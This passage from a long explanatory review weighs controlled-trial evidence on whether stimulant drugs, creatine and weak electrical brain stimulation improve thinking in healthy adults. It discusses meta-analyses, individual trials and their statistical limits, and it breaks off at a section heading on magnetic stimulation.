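Nobody has measured the curve in humans well enough to put numbers on it. Two small brain-scan studies found that people with a larger working memory also make more dopamine, but *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex cognitive function in primates* treats the link as unconfirmed until larger studies replicate it. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting* (Sambeth, Toth and Blokland, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which methylphenidate helped working memory most in people who started with poor working memory. The best level also appears to differ between mental functions, so a dose that steadies attention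 may be too high for a task that requires a change of approach.

### Pooled results for rested adults

Roberts and colleagues analyzed 47 studies and did a separate meta-analysis for each of three drugs. Their average for modafinil was 0.12. When a study used several doses or levels of difficulty, they took the highest dose and the hardest level, so their choices should not have hidden a benefit that appears only on demanding tasks. They sorted the tasks by the main ability each one tests. An asterisk marks statistically significant averages.

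| Ability tested | Modafinil | Methylphenidate | Amphetamine |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks together | 0.12* | 0.21* | 0.21 |
| Recall | 0.09 | 0.43* | −0.10 |
| Sustained attention | −0.13 | 0.42* | 1.08 |
| Inhibitory control (holding back a habitual response) | 0.27 | 0.27* | 0.21 |
| Updating (replacing old items in working memory) | 0.28* | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Spatial working memory | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
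| Switching between tasks | −0.02 | 0.02 | too few studies |
| Selective attention | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.98 |

Methylphenidate has the best record. Its average effect across all measures is 0.21 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range of 0.09 to 0.32. Its effect on recall is 0.43, though only four studies measured it. A gain of that size on an IQ test would be about 6 points. But methylphenidate had no measurable effect on updating, switching or spatial working memory, which a rise in general intelligence should also have improved.

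Modafinil's statistically significant effect on updating is weaker evidence than it appears, because a drug that does nothing has a 34 percent chance of producing at least one significant result when tested on eight independent abilities. Roberts and colleagues also found no significant difference between modafinil's effects on the various abilities, so there is little reason to think that it improves updating in particular. A further test indicated that modafinil's overall effect is smaller than 0.2.

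Roberts and colleagues concluded that amphetamine brings no improvement and that researchers can probably stop investigating it. This conclusion is too strong, because the data are compatible with no benefit and also with a benefit twice as large as methylphenidate's average. Amphetamine's average effect was the same as methylphenidate's, but the results varied so much that the true value could be anywhere from −0.06 to 0.47. The two very large figures for attention come from two or three studies each, and their uncertainty ranges extend below zero.

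In an earlier meta-analysis, *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, Ilieva and colleagues (2015) pooled 48 studies of amphetamine and methylphenidate with 1,409 participants. They found a gain of 0.20 in inhibitory control and in memory tested soon after learning, and 0.45 in memory tested after a delay. The 0.45 is close to the later estimate for recall on methylphenidate. However, they also found signs of publication bias in the delayed-memory results, so the largest benefit in this literature is also one of those most likely to be exaggerated.

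### Why reviews of modafinil disagree

Kredlow and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, pooled 19 trials of single doses and found an average gain of 0.10 standard deviations (uncertainty range 0.05 to 0.15). People who took 200 milligrams did no better than people who took 100. The upside-down U predicts this for doses near its peak, but when the average effect is this small, the doses could hardly differ much anyway, so the result is a weak test of the theory.

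In the most favorable review, *Modafinil for cognitive neuroenhancement in healthy non-sleep-deprived subjects* (2015), Battleday and Brem evaluated 24 studies from 1990 to 2014 and found that modafinil's benefits became more consistent as the tasks became longer and more complex. Many of the older studies used very basic tests, which psychologists had designed to detect impairment in neurological patients and which healthy students find easy. In the University of Oxford's *Review of ‘smart drug’ shows modafinil does enhance cognition* (2015), the president of the European College of Neuropsychopharmacology called modafinil the first real example of a smart drug.

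The reviews differ partly because they measure different things. Battleday and Brem reported how many studies had found an improvement, and Kredlow and colleagues averaged the size of the improvements. A drug that helped a little on nearly every complex task could be consistent with both reviews. But a count of positive studies can mislead when the studies are small. If 20 people take the drug and 20 others take a placebo, the difference between them must be about 0.64 SD to be statistically significant. When the true effect is 0.1 SD, any significant result from a study that size overstates it at least sixfold. Complex tasks also produce many possible scores, such as time, errors and number of steps, which gives researchers more chances to find a significant difference.

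The reviewers also disagree about which abilities improve:

- In 2010, Dimitris Repantis and colleagues found that modafinil improved attention in rested people and nothing else.
- Battleday and Brem found improvements in planning and decision-making, and none in working memory.
- Roberts and colleagues found an improvement in one part of working memory, and an average for sustained attention that was slightly below zero.

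Some of this disagreement comes from how the reviewers classified the tasks. Roberts and colleagues counted the Tower of London, a puzzle in which people move balls between pegs in as few steps as possible, as a test of inhibitory control. Others would call it planning. But if modafinil strongly improved one ability, reviewers working with many of the same studies should have agreed on which one. It seems more likely that modafinil slightly affects alertness, and that this effect shows up on different tests in different studies because the samples are small.

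The claim about complex tasks still matters for anyone who wants better scientists, since research is among the most complex tasks. Two trials tested this claim with problems much harder than the Stroop test.

### The knapsack trial

Bowman and colleagues used the knapsack problem, a puzzle in which a person chooses items to put in a bag. Each item has a weight and a value, and the aim is to get the greatest total value without going over a weight limit. Suppose that the limit is 10 and there are three items:

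- item A, with weight 6 and value 12
- item B, with weight 5 and value 9
- item C, with weight 5 and value 8.

The best choice is B and C, for a total of 17. Starting with A, the item with the most value for its weight, gives a total of only 12 because nothing else then fits in the bag. The number of combinations grows quickly with more items, so people need a systematic way to search.

In this crossover trial, 40 adults aged 18 to 35 each took every treatment, in four sessions at least a week apart. The treatments were 30 milligrams of methylphenidate, 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil and a placebo, all in identical capsules. The drug doses are at the high end of what doctors prescribe. An hour and a half after taking the capsule, each person attempted eight puzzles of 10 or 12 items, twice each, with four minutes per attempt.

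Participants found the best solution about half the time. The drugs did not significantly change this rate, though it trended slightly downward. The total value in the bag fell significantly on the drugs, but only by about 0.003 on a scale where the best possible bag scores 1. The trial's registration, *Pharmaceutical enhancement of complex problem-solving in healthy adults* (2017), lists accuracy as the primary outcome and closeness to the best value as a secondary one. These results suggest that the drugs did not help, and provide only weak evidence that they made the solutions worse.

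The drugs had a much clearer effect on effort. People on methylphenidate spent 29 seconds longer on each puzzle than people on placebo, and people on dextroamphetamine spent 19 seconds longer. On either drug, they also moved items in and out of the bag six or seven more times. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest puzzles as on the hardest ones on placebo. Modafinil had smaller effects on both time and moves, and neither was statistically significant.

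Bowman and colleagues measured the quality of this effort by the average value gained per move, which fell on all three drugs. It fell partly because anyone who makes more moves and ends up with the same bag must gain less per move. The first full bag that people put together, before they began to revise it, also had fewer items in common with the best solution when they were on the drugs, which is better evidence of poorer thinking. Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs made people search more persistently and less systematically.

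The trial also showed a strong form of baseline dependence. People who gained more value per move than average on placebo tended to gain less than average on each of the drugs, and vice versa. If this is right, stimulants are especially unsuitable for making the most able people more able. But the finding may be wrong, because some of the details are odd. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine act in similar ways, yet people who did relatively well on one tended to do relatively badly on the other. Scores on a standard set of memory and reaction-time tests did not predict who would benefit. The reversal needs to be replicated in a second trial before anyone relies on it.

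### The chess trial

Franke, Gränsmark and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, modafinil, and caffeine for cognitive enhancement in chess*, tested 39 male chess players, again with a crossover design. The players took two doses of modafinil (200 milligrams each), methylphenidate (20 milligrams each), caffeine (200 milligrams each) or a placebo. They then played twenty 15-minute games over two sessions against the program Fritz 12, which the researchers had adjusted to match each player's strength.

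On all three drugs, the players thought for longer and lost more games on time. When Franke and colleagues counted every game, the drugs made no significant difference to the results. Modafinil and methylphenidate improved scores only when the researchers excluded games lost on time or adjusted for how long the games took. Press coverage gave the improvement more prominence than this condition. IBTimes UK's headline was *Chess players on cognitive-enhancing drugs win more matches* (2017).

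Leaving out those games introduces a bias. A player is most likely to run out of time in a difficult position, and many such games would have ended in a loss anyway. Players on the drugs lost more games on time, so the adjustment removes more difficult games from their sessions than from the placebo sessions, which makes the drugs look better. Even so, the finding is plausible, because chess players generally do better with more time to think. Learning and the Brain's *This is Your Chess on Ritalin* asks whether players could get the same benefit by deliberately slowing down, but the trial had no group that did so.

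People took longer in both trials, and the extra time may have helped in chess but not with the knapsack problems. Experience may explain the difference. A practiced chess player given another ten seconds has good ideas to compare, while a student who has never seen a knapsack problem may only rearrange the items. If so, stimulants would be more useful to experts than the knapsack trial suggests, but they would still be increasing the amount of thinking experts do without improving its quality.

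### Memory, exams and lower doses

The best evidence for a benefit is for memory. Repantis, Bovy and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive enhancement effects of stimulants*, divided 48 young men into three groups and gave each man a placebo in one session and his group's stimulant in another. The stimulants were 20 milligrams of methylphenidate, 200 milligrams of modafinil and 200 milligrams of caffeine. The men learned a list of 72 words, and the researchers telephoned them a day later to test their recall. The methylphenidate group remembered an average of about 21 words after taking the drug, compared with 14 after placebo. Caffeine shortened reaction times. Modafinil had no significant effect on any test.

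This trial also tested abstract reasoning by asking people to choose the figure that completes a pattern. Such tests are among the better single measures of general intelligence. None of the three drugs produced a significant gain. The men correctly answered 74 percent of the items they attempted on methylphenidate, compared with 68 percent on placebo. The difference is about a quarter of an SD, and with 16 men in the group it could easily be due to chance.

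Sambeth and colleagues asked whether better memory leads to better exam results. They gave 75 university students 35 minutes to study four short texts and examined them the next day. One group took 20 milligrams of methylphenidate before studying, another took it before the exam, and the third took only placebos. The drug affected the students' heart rate and blood pressure as expected, so the dose was active. The three groups' exam scores did not differ significantly.

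The trial was too small to establish the claim in the paper's title, that methylphenidate does not improve exam performance. With groups of about 25, a difference has to be nearly 0.6 SD to reach significance. Students who took the drug before studying answered 14.8 of the 24 factual questions correctly, compared with 13.1 in the placebo group, a gain of about half an SD and close to what the word-list studies would predict. On multiple-choice questions that required them to draw a conclusion from the text, they answered 12.7 correctly, compared with 13.5 in the placebo group. These differences may be noise, and a Bayesian analysis by Sambeth and colleagues favored no effect. But the results are also what one would see if the drug helped people remember facts without improving their reasoning.

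Lower doses have not done better. *Study: Ritalin improves numeric memory but not overall cognition in non-ADHD adults* (Setionago, 2025) reports a crossover trial at Swinburne University of Technology in Australia, in which 25 healthy adults took 10 milligrams of methylphenidate. They made fewer errors on a test of working memory for numbers, but their reaction times, general working memory and efficiency at scanning a scene did not improve. *Methylphenidate as a cognitive enhancer in healthy young people* (Batistela et al., 2016) reports no effect on thinking at any of several doses, although the participants felt better. Many participants had scored at or near the maximum on the attention tests, so they had little room to improve.

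### Creatine

Creatine is one of the most promising of the many supplements marketed as nootropics. Cells use it to store energy that they can release quickly, and athletes have taken it safely for decades. It is important to the brain, since children with rare genetic defects that prevent them from making or transporting it have severe intellectual disability. In an early trial, Rae and colleagues gave 45 young vegetarians, whose diet contains almost no creatine, 5 grams a day for six weeks. Scores rose by about 1 SD on both a reasoning test and a working memory test. On a full IQ test, a gain that size would reach Benson-Tilsen's medium band.

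Sandkühler, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive performance*, repeated the experiment with 123 people, about half of them vegetarians. They registered their plans in advance, and everyone took creatine for six weeks and a placebo for six weeks, in random order. One of the two main tests was Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a demanding test of abstract reasoning. The other was the backward digit span, in which people hear a series of numbers and repeat it in reverse. The results were:

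- On Raven's matrices, people solved 12.4 problems after creatine and 12.2 after the placebo. The effect size is 0.09, or about 1 IQ point.
- On the digit span, they got 8.9 series right after creatine and 8.4 after the placebo. The effect size is 0.17, or about 2.5 IQ points.

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. Creatine did not improve performance on any of the study's other tests of attention, memory and verbal fluency, and vegetarians did not benefit more than meat eaters.

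The trial gives strong evidence against an effect as large as the one Rae and colleagues found. The top of the uncertainty range is about 4 IQ points for the matrices and 5 for the digit span. A benefit of 1 or 2 points remains possible, and Sandkühler and colleagues point out that a small effect would be valuable if many people took a cheap, safe supplement. Some participants may have known which powder they were taking, since the creatine did not dissolve completely. Of the 73 asked to guess the order, 59 percent were right, only slightly better than chance.

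A later meta-analysis, *The effects of creatine supplementation on cognitive function in adults* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2024), pooled 16 trials with 492 participants and reported a gain of 0.31 in memory but none in overall cognitive function. In a commentary on the paper, Citherlet (2026) explains that several trials had given the same people many memory tests, and the meta-analysis entered each test as though it were a separate study. One trial of 28 women contributed at least seven tests, so the calculation treated them as nearly 200 people, which made the average look far more precise than it was. An earlier meta-analysis had made the same mistake, and after its researchers corrected it, the effect on memory remained significant only in older adults.

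Creatine may also do so little because not much of it reaches the brain. Machado (2026) reports in *Creatine and cognitive function* that supplements raise brain creatine by only about 3 to 10 percent, and that some studies detected no increase. Creatine does not pass easily from the blood into the brain, and the brain, which makes its own supply, tends to make less when more arrives from outside. A tired brain may be better able to use the extra energy. Gordji-Nejad, Matusch and colleagues (2026) found in *Single-Dose Creatine Reduces Sleep Deprivation-Induced Deterioration in Cognitive Performance* that a large dose partly protected the performance of people who stayed awake for 21 hours. Creatine, like modafinil, may therefore be better at restoring a tired person's performance than at enhancing a rested person's.

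### Small trials and large effects

None of these trials has shown a gain in general intelligence, though few were designed to measure it. Rae and colleagues' creatine trial came closest, with a large gain on two quite different tests, but a larger trial did not reproduce it. Methylphenidate, modafinil and caffeine have not significantly improved scores on reasoning tests, and neither did creatine in the larger trial. When a stimulant does help, it improves some abilities and leaves others unchanged.

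These trials are too small to detect small effects, and critics often dismiss them for their size. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.1 SD, researchers would need about 1,600 people on the drug and as many on a placebo. A crossover trial needs fewer because it compares people with themselves, but it would still need around 470. No trial described here had close to that many. It is quite possible, then, that modafinil or methylphenidate raises general intelligence by one or two IQ points without anyone noticing.

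Researchers could, however, detect a gain of 1 SD with about 17 people in each group, and many trials have been larger. If a single ordinary dose of any of the main stimulants gave the average healthy person such a gain on reasoning problems, researchers would almost certainly have seen it by now. The evidence against large immediate effects is therefore much better than the evidence about small ones.

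A few people could still benefit enormously without this showing in the average. A trial in which each person takes the drug once cannot identify them, because someone who does well on the drug may just have had a good day. Researchers would have to give each person both the drug and the placebo several times. The spread of scores provides indirect evidence, because scores should be more spread out on the drug than on placebo if a few people improved greatly while everyone else stayed the same. In the knapsack trial, the spread in the quality of people's effort narrowed on all three drugs.

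The trials are least informative about long use. Roberts and colleagues could analyze only single doses, and they used the first day's results from longer studies. The body may adapt to a stimulant taken every day, so that its benefit fades. The benefit might also accumulate. A student who remembers somewhat more of each lecture for four years could finish with a much better command of the subject, even if the drug never made hard problems easier to solve. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign students to months of treatment and then test what they had learned after the drug had worn off. Creatine trials have lasted weeks or months, but trials of the prescription stimulants usually last no more than a day.

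## Controlled trials of electrical and magnetic brain stimulation

In healthy adults, brain stimulation has not produced larger gains than drugs. Researchers had hoped it would, because they can choose when to stimulate and the stimulation acts mainly on the region near the electrodes or coil, whereas a drug spreads through the whole brain and acts for hours. Weak electrical stimulation improves attention by about 0.2 SD on average, and that estimate is probably too high. Magnetic pulses delivered during a task tend to make people worse at it. The largest gains come from stimulating people while they practice a skill, but there is little evidence that these gains extend far beyond that skill.

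### What each method does to neurons

The inside of a resting neuron is at a lower voltage than the fluid around it. Signals from other neurons raise this voltage, and a rise of about 20 millivolts (mV) makes the neuron fire. An electric field across the tissue slightly raises or lowers the voltage.

In tDCS, current flows from one electrode, the anode, to another, the cathode. Most researchers assume that neurons under the anode come a little closer to firing and those under the cathode move a little further from it. Liu, Vöröslakos and colleagues (2018), in *Immediate neurophysiological effects of transcranial electrical stimulation*, call this an oversimplification, because the effect depends on which way each neuron points relative to the electric field. The human cortex is deeply folded, so an anode can excite some neurons beneath it and inhibit others. A session of ten or twenty minutes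 may also strengthen or weaken connections between neurons, which could leave an effect after the current stops.

The current in tACS keeps reversing, so it alternately moves the same neurons closer to firing and further from it. Large groups of neurons already tend to fire in rhythm, and some of these rhythms change with a person's mental state. For example, the rhythm at about 10 cycles per second (10 Hz) varies with attention. tACS is meant to cause entrainment, in which neurons shift the timing of their firing to match the current, without necessarily firing more often.

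The randomly varying current of tRNS could help through stochastic resonance. Suppose a neuron needs an input of 10 units to fire and a faint signal never rises above 9. The neuron stays silent and the signal is lost. If random noise adds or subtracts up to 2 units, the neuron sometimes fires, but only when the signal is at 8 or above, so its firing now carries some information about the signal. Noise of 20 units would make it fire almost regardless of the signal, so its firing would carry little information. Nobody has established that tRNS works this way in people, and the current may instead act on the channels that let sodium into neurons.

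TMS is far stronger. The magnetic field from its coil passes through the scalp and skull almost unimpeded and induces an electric field of roughly 100 volts per meter (V/m) in the cortex below. A single pulse over the right spot makes the hand twitch. Repeated pulses can also change how excitable the region is afterward. Slow trains, about one pulse a second, tend to reduce excitability and fast trains tend to increase it, though the effects vary a good deal between people.

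### How much current reaches the brain

Most trials of electrical stimulation use 1 to 2 milliamperes (mA) at the scalp. To find out how much of this gets through, Vöröslakos, Takeuchi and colleagues (2018), in *Direct effects of transcranial electric stimulation on brain circuits*, put recording electrodes into the brains of human cadavers and passed current through the head. Skin and other soft tissue diverted 58 percent of it, and the skull stopped another 16 percent. The field in the brain rose in proportion to the current at the scalp:

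field (V/m) = 0.13 × current (mA) + 0.04.

At 2 mA, this gives a field of 0.3 V/m. In living rats, the same researchers found that a field had to reach about 1 V/m before it affected the firing of neurons. They estimated that producing a field that strong in a person would take about 6 mA at the scalp, though their formula gives a little more than 7 mA.

Tissue conducts differently after death, so recordings from living people are a useful check. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Measurements and models of electric fields in the in vivo human brain*, recorded from ten epilepsy patients who already had brain electrodes in preparation for surgery. They passed up to 1 mA through each patient's scalp, then adjusted a computer model of the patient's head to match the recordings. According to the models, the strongest field in the cortex at 2 mA is about 0.8 V/m, but 95 percent of the brain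 receives less than 0.28 V/m. A *Correction* (2018) explains that the paper's first version halved the recorded values because the team had misunderstood how the stimulator specified its current.

Liu and colleagues report that a field of 1 V/m shifts a neuron's voltage by about 0.2 mV. Even at the strongest point, then, 2 mA produces a shift of

0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 mV,

which is less than 1 percent of the 20 mV that a resting neuron needs in order to fire. Random fluctuations inside a neuron are at least as large, at 0.2 to 0.4 mV. The brain also generates fields of its own. Those that accompany slow waves in the cortex measure 1 to 2 V/m, and one rhythm in the hippocampus, a region essential for memory, produces about 4 V/m.

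*Transcranial electrical stimulation* (Krause, Vieira and Pack, 2023) argues that experiments have refuted some researchers' inference that weak currents don't affect the brain directly and change behavior only through tingling skin, stimulation of the eyes or a placebo effect. Neurons in a working brain are often close to firing, so a weak electric field can determine whether one fires now or a few milliseconds later. No known mechanism would make a field ineffective below some minimum strength.

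*Induced neural phase precession through exogenous electric fields* describes an experiment in which researchers applied transcranial alternating current stimulation (tACS) to an awake monkey, with fields between about 0.1 and 0.75 V/m around the recording electrodes. Of 81 neurons, 46 shifted their firing to match a 10 Hz current. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the current's rhythm and 1 means perfect timing, these neurons went from an average of 0.05 to 0.20. The weak current slightly biased when the neurons fired but did not make them fire faster.

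That bias competes with the brain's own rhythms. In *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing* (2022), Krause, Vieira and colleagues report that tACS readily entrained monkeys' neurons when they were firing independently of these rhythms. When the neurons were already following a strong rhythm, the same current often made their firing less rhythmic. A current meant to reinforce a useful rhythm may therefore disrupt it in someone whose rhythm is already strong. This is a possible physical basis for baseline dependence, but nobody has shown that it explains the results of human trials.

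### Why researchers cannot simply use more current

Discomfort in the skin limits the current before effects on the brain do. Currents above 1 or 2 mA can cause itching, burning or pain, depending on the electrodes. Vöröslakos and colleagues reached 7.5 mA in 19 volunteers by switching the current rapidly between several pairs of electrodes, so that no patch of skin received all of it. The volunteers' brain waves began to change at about 4.5 mA. From that level upward, every volunteer felt tingling and slight burning, and many felt dizzy or saw a flickering light with their eyes closed. Nearly all had a metallic taste in the mouth, and one volunteer asked to stop.

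Liu and colleagues report that doctors once used much stronger currents, up to 40 mA, along with medication to anesthetize patients for more than 500 operations, but gave up the method because of serious side effects. In sedated macaques, it took 50 to 120 mA to produce a visible muscle twitch.

Even a strong current that caused no pain would be a crude way to improve thinking. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons spread over roughly 2,000 square centimeters, so a common 25-square-centimeter electrode pad covers something like 200 million of them. One idea or memory differs from another in which of those neurons fire and when, and an experimenter who can set only the strength and rhythm of a single current cannot specify that. Liu and colleagues distinguish several ways a field might influence a network, and imposing a new pattern requires the strongest field. At ordinary strengths,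 stimulation may make a region more responsive or reinforce a rhythm, but the content has to come from the task, which is a good reason to combine stimulation with practice.

Narrowing the electric field weakens it. Temporal interference uses two high-frequency currents that produce a slower rhythm where they overlap inside the head. *Temporal interference stimulation disrupts spike timing in the primate brain* estimates that its effect is about 80 percent weaker than that of conventional tACS at the same current. *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex* also reports weaker fields with a focused arrangement of electrodes than with an unfocused one. Implanted electrodes and focused ultrasound partly avoid this tradeoff.

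### Pooled results for weak currents

The most skeptical analysis, *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015), examined single sessions of tDCS. It combined results only if at least two research groups had measured the same outcome with the active electrode in the same place and the same timing. The 59 resulting analyses covered tasks such as the Stroop test, mental arithmetic, picture naming and several kinds of memory, and none showed a significant effect.

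Other researchers objected that the method would have hidden real effects. The rule about two research groups excluded many studies, and dividing the rest into 59 analyses left little data in each. Critics also said that Horvath and colleagues were inconsistent about which result to use when a study reported several. The absence of any significant result is a little suspicious, because 59 independent analyses should have produced about three by chance even if tDCS did nothing. Some of the analyses probably drew on the same experiments, so three is only a rough expectation, but finding none suggests that the analyses could not detect much.

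Mancuso, Ilieva and colleagues (2016), in *Does Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Improve Healthy Working Memory?*, analyzed 31 articles on tDCS. To make the test fairer, they left out the easiest versions of the tasks, obtained missing figures from nine of the twelve researchers they contacted, and decided in advance how to choose among several outcomes. Anodal stimulation of the left prefrontal cortex improved working memory slightly, but the benefit was no longer significant once they corrected for publication bias. Stimulating the right prefrontal or right parietal cortex had no significant effect.

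They found a small benefit when stimulation was part of working memory training, and concluded that this was where tDCS had the most potential. But Simonsmeier, Grabner and colleagues (2018), in *Electrical brain stimulation (tES) improves learning more than performance*, point out that this result rests on ten effect sizes, and that seven unpublished studies with null results would be enough to make it nonsignificant.

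Stimulation has a better record on attention. *Effects of publicly available non-invasive brain stimulation on attentional functions*, a preregistered meta-analysis of 58 randomized trials with 295 outcomes, reports an average gain of 0.24 SD, with an uncertainty range of 0.12 to 0.36. Heterogeneity was high, with 61 percent of the variation between results not explained by chance, so the trials' true effects probably differ. A gain of 0.24 SD on an IQ test would be 3.6 points, but the true average is probably smaller because there were signs of publication bias.

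*Effects of Transcranial Random Noise Stimulation On Cognitive Functions in Healthy Adults* (2026) combines 13 tRNS trials with 403 participants in total. The average effect was 0.17, with a range of −0.06 to 0.40, which includes zero. Trials that delivered the current during the task averaged 0.37 and those that delivered it beforehand averaged 0.00, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 0.37 comes from only six trials, three of which measured golf putting, dart throwing and tracking a target by hand, so it is weak evidence that tRNS improves thinking.

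None of these meta-analyses pooled scores on intelligence tests. They suggest that one session of weak current has an average effect of a few tenths of an SD at most on fairly simple tasks. That is similar to the effect of the stimulants, but the evidence is weaker because the studies vary so much.

Pooling studies cannot fix problems in how researchers report them. In *A Verification Report of Three Meta-Analyses in Transcranial Direct-Current Stimulation-Motor Learning Research*, Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026) reproduced the average effects in all three papers. But the papers left out so much about their methods that readers could not judge whether the procedures were sound, and their tests for publication bias could not show how serious it was. The papers covered motor learning, so the criticism may not apply to every meta-analysis of brain stimulation and thinking.

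### Settings and individual differences

Supporters of stimulation often attribute weak average effects to poor settings. If some combination of current, duration and electrode position works well, averaging it with many bad ones would hide its effect. Santander, Leslie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards optimized methodological parameters for maximizing the behavioral effects*, looked for such a combination in 721 effects from 106 reports on tDCS. They examined ten features of the experiments, including the brain region, the strength and duration of the current, the number of sessions and whether stimulation came before or during the task.

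Most of the features did not consistently predict the results. Across all tasks, studies that compared people with themselves tended to show larger effects than studies that compared separate groups, and stimulation with the cathode tended to do less than stimulation with the anode. Even these patterns mostly disappeared when the researchers analyzed each kind of task separately. The currents ranged from 0.25 to 5 mA, and a treatment that works would normally do more at twenty times the dose. However, the effect may not rise steadily with the current. In one earlier experiment on the motor cortex, 1 mA reduced excitability and 2 mA increased it. The lack of a pattern could mean that most of the reported effects are noise, or that the best settings depend on details nobody has worked out. Either way, a person buying a device today has little basis for choosing how to use it.

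People may differ more than stimulation settings do. Skulls vary in thickness and cortical folds vary in shape, so a 2 mA current produces different electric fields in different heads. In *Increased variability in response to transcranial direct current stimulation*, Fromm, Trujillo-Llano and colleagues (2025) compared 384 young adults with 390 older ones across 19 studies. Under active tDCS, the young adults' scores were 21 percent less spread out, relative to their average, than the older adults' scores. Fromm and colleagues conclude that age makes the response to stimulation more variable.

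Their data don't establish this. Under sham stimulation, the young adults' scores were about 16 percent less spread out than the older adults' scores. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is close to 21 percent, and older people may vary more on these tasks with or without a current. As with drugs, only repeated sessions with the same people could identify strong responders.

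### Mathematics training

The most promising results come from pairing stimulation with learning. Simonsmeier and colleagues pooled 246 effects from 35 studies of language and mathematics. The average gain was 0.21 SD when people received stimulation while taking a test and 0.71 SD when they received it while learning the material. The larger gain would be important in a classroom, and it has a plausible mechanism, since anodal tDCS reduces GABA, which tends to be lower when people learn well.

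The larger figure comes mainly from nine studies, some of which contributed many effects, and the inclusion rules allowed samples as small as four people. It also measures how well people learned particular words or calculations, not their general intelligence.

Much of the work on mathematics comes from Roi Cohen Kadosh and his collaborators. An early trial taught people to use invented symbols as digits (Cohen Kadosh, Soskic and colleagues, 2010, *Modulating Neuronal Activity Produces Specific and Long-Lasting Changes in Numerical Competence*). They practiced for six days with tDCS over both parietal lobes, which lie toward the top and back of the brain and are important for handling numbers. Current in one direction improved their grasp of the symbols, and current in the other direction impaired it. *Understanding the Effects of Transcranial Electrical Stimulation in Numerical Cognition*,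 a later review, notes that the improvement was still present six months later on tests with the trained symbols. A placebo effect would not easily explain why the result depended on the direction of the current, but the trial had only 15 participants in three groups.

The group later tested tRNS in *Transcranial random noise stimulation mitigates increased difficulty in an arithmetic learning task* (Popescu, Krause and colleagues, 2016), training people in arithmetic for five days. They stimulated the prefrontal cortex for the first three days, when learners are still working out a method, and the parietal cortex for the last two, when recall becomes more important. Some problems were harder to learn because they came up less often. Stimulation helped only with these harder problems, and it did not improve attention or working memory, which a rise in general ability probably would have improved.

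More recently, researchers have studied who benefits. *Human neuronal excitation/inhibition balance explains and predicts neurostimulation induced learning benefits* describes a trial in which volunteers learned mathematics during 20 minutes of tRNS or a sham. Those who gained most had brain activity that suggested low excitation relative to inhibition. *Functional connectivity and GABAergic signaling modulate the enhancement effect of neurostimulation* (Zacharopoulos, Dehghani and colleagues, 2025) reports on 72 young adults who practiced arithmetic for five days. Stimulating the prefrontal cortex improved calculation mainly in people with weak connections between the prefrontal and parietal regions, who would otherwise have tended to learn more slowly. Journalists reasonably concluded that the method works best for people who struggle with mathematics, as in Andrei's *This study suggests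 zapping people's brains could make them better at math* (2025).

If these findings hold up, tRNS could help with teaching, but it would be a poor way to produce better mathematicians because the people already strongest in mathematics would gain least. Researchers outside this group also need to replicate the results. Another team applied tRNS over the parietal cortex while people added two-digit numbers and found no effect, but that experiment involved no training, so it did not test the main claim.

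Cohen Kadosh's laboratory also produced the best-known evidence that stimulation can improve one mental ability while impairing another. In *The Mental Cost of Cognitive Enhancement* (2013), Teresa Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh again trained people on invented digits, stimulating the parietal cortex in one group and the prefrontal cortex in another. The parietal group learned the digits faster than the sham group but processed them less automatically afterward, while the prefrontal group showed the opposite pattern.

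The researchers measured automaticity with a version of the Stroop test, in which a person sees two digits of different sizes and says which is physically larger. People who read digits automatically answer more slowly when the lower number is printed larger, because the digits' values interfere with the answer. This slowdown shows that they no longer have to think about what the digits mean.

The experiment fits Hills and Hertwig's view that improving one ability can impair another. But it involved only about 20 people, and its result does not fit easily with the 2010 trial, in which parietal stimulation in one direction had improved automatic processing. The experiment gives researchers a good reason to test abilities they are not trying to improve, but it is too small to show that every gain from stimulation impairs another ability.

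### Memory rhythms and reasoning

During deep sleep, slow waves of activity cross the cortex about once a second, and they seem to help the brain retain what it learned during the day. In *Boosting slow oscillations during sleep potentiates memory* (2006), Lisa Marshall and colleagues tried to strengthen these waves in 13 students with an electrical current that rose and fell at 0.75 Hz. The students learned pairs of words in the evening. The next morning they recalled almost five more pairs than they had the evening before, compared with about two more after a night of sham stimulation. The result attracted much attention because it suggested that people could improve their memory while asleep.

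Later attempts have often failed. Gregory Sahlem and colleagues (2015), using a somewhat different waveform, found that stimulation during deep sleep improved memory no more than sham stimulation did. *Low frequency transcranial electrical stimulation does not entrain sleep rhythms* reports recordings from inside the brains of 13 surgical patients who received currents at 0.75 or 1 Hz. The brain's own slow waves strongly controlled the timing of faster sleep rhythms, but the applied current did not. The current might work in some other way, but the explanation that motivated the original experiment now looks unlikely.

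Robert Reinhart and John Nguyen (2019) applied tACS over the frontal and temporal regions of awake adults in their sixties and seventies, using a frequency chosen for each person. After 25 minutes, the older adults did about as well on a working memory task as people in their twenties. The stimulation restored working memory rather than enhancing it, as implied by the paper's title, *Working memory revived in older adults by synchronizing rhythmic brain circuits*.

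A few experiments have tested reasoning directly. Emiliano Santarnecchi and colleagues (2013) applied tACS at several frequencies over the left frontal lobe while volunteers worked on abstract puzzles similar to those in Raven's matrices. Such puzzles measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which is closely related to g. At 40 Hz, people solved the more complex logical puzzles faster, but they did not solve puzzles that had previously been too hard for them.

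Nathan Ward and colleagues (2017) assigned 318 healthy young adults to one of five programs lasting four months. People who combined computer-based training with exercise and brain stimulation learned the trained tasks better than those who did only the computer training. Since everyone who received stimulation also exercised, this comparison can't show how much the current contributed. Better learning of the trained tasks is also a much weaker result than a rise in fluid intelligence.

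### Magnetic stimulation

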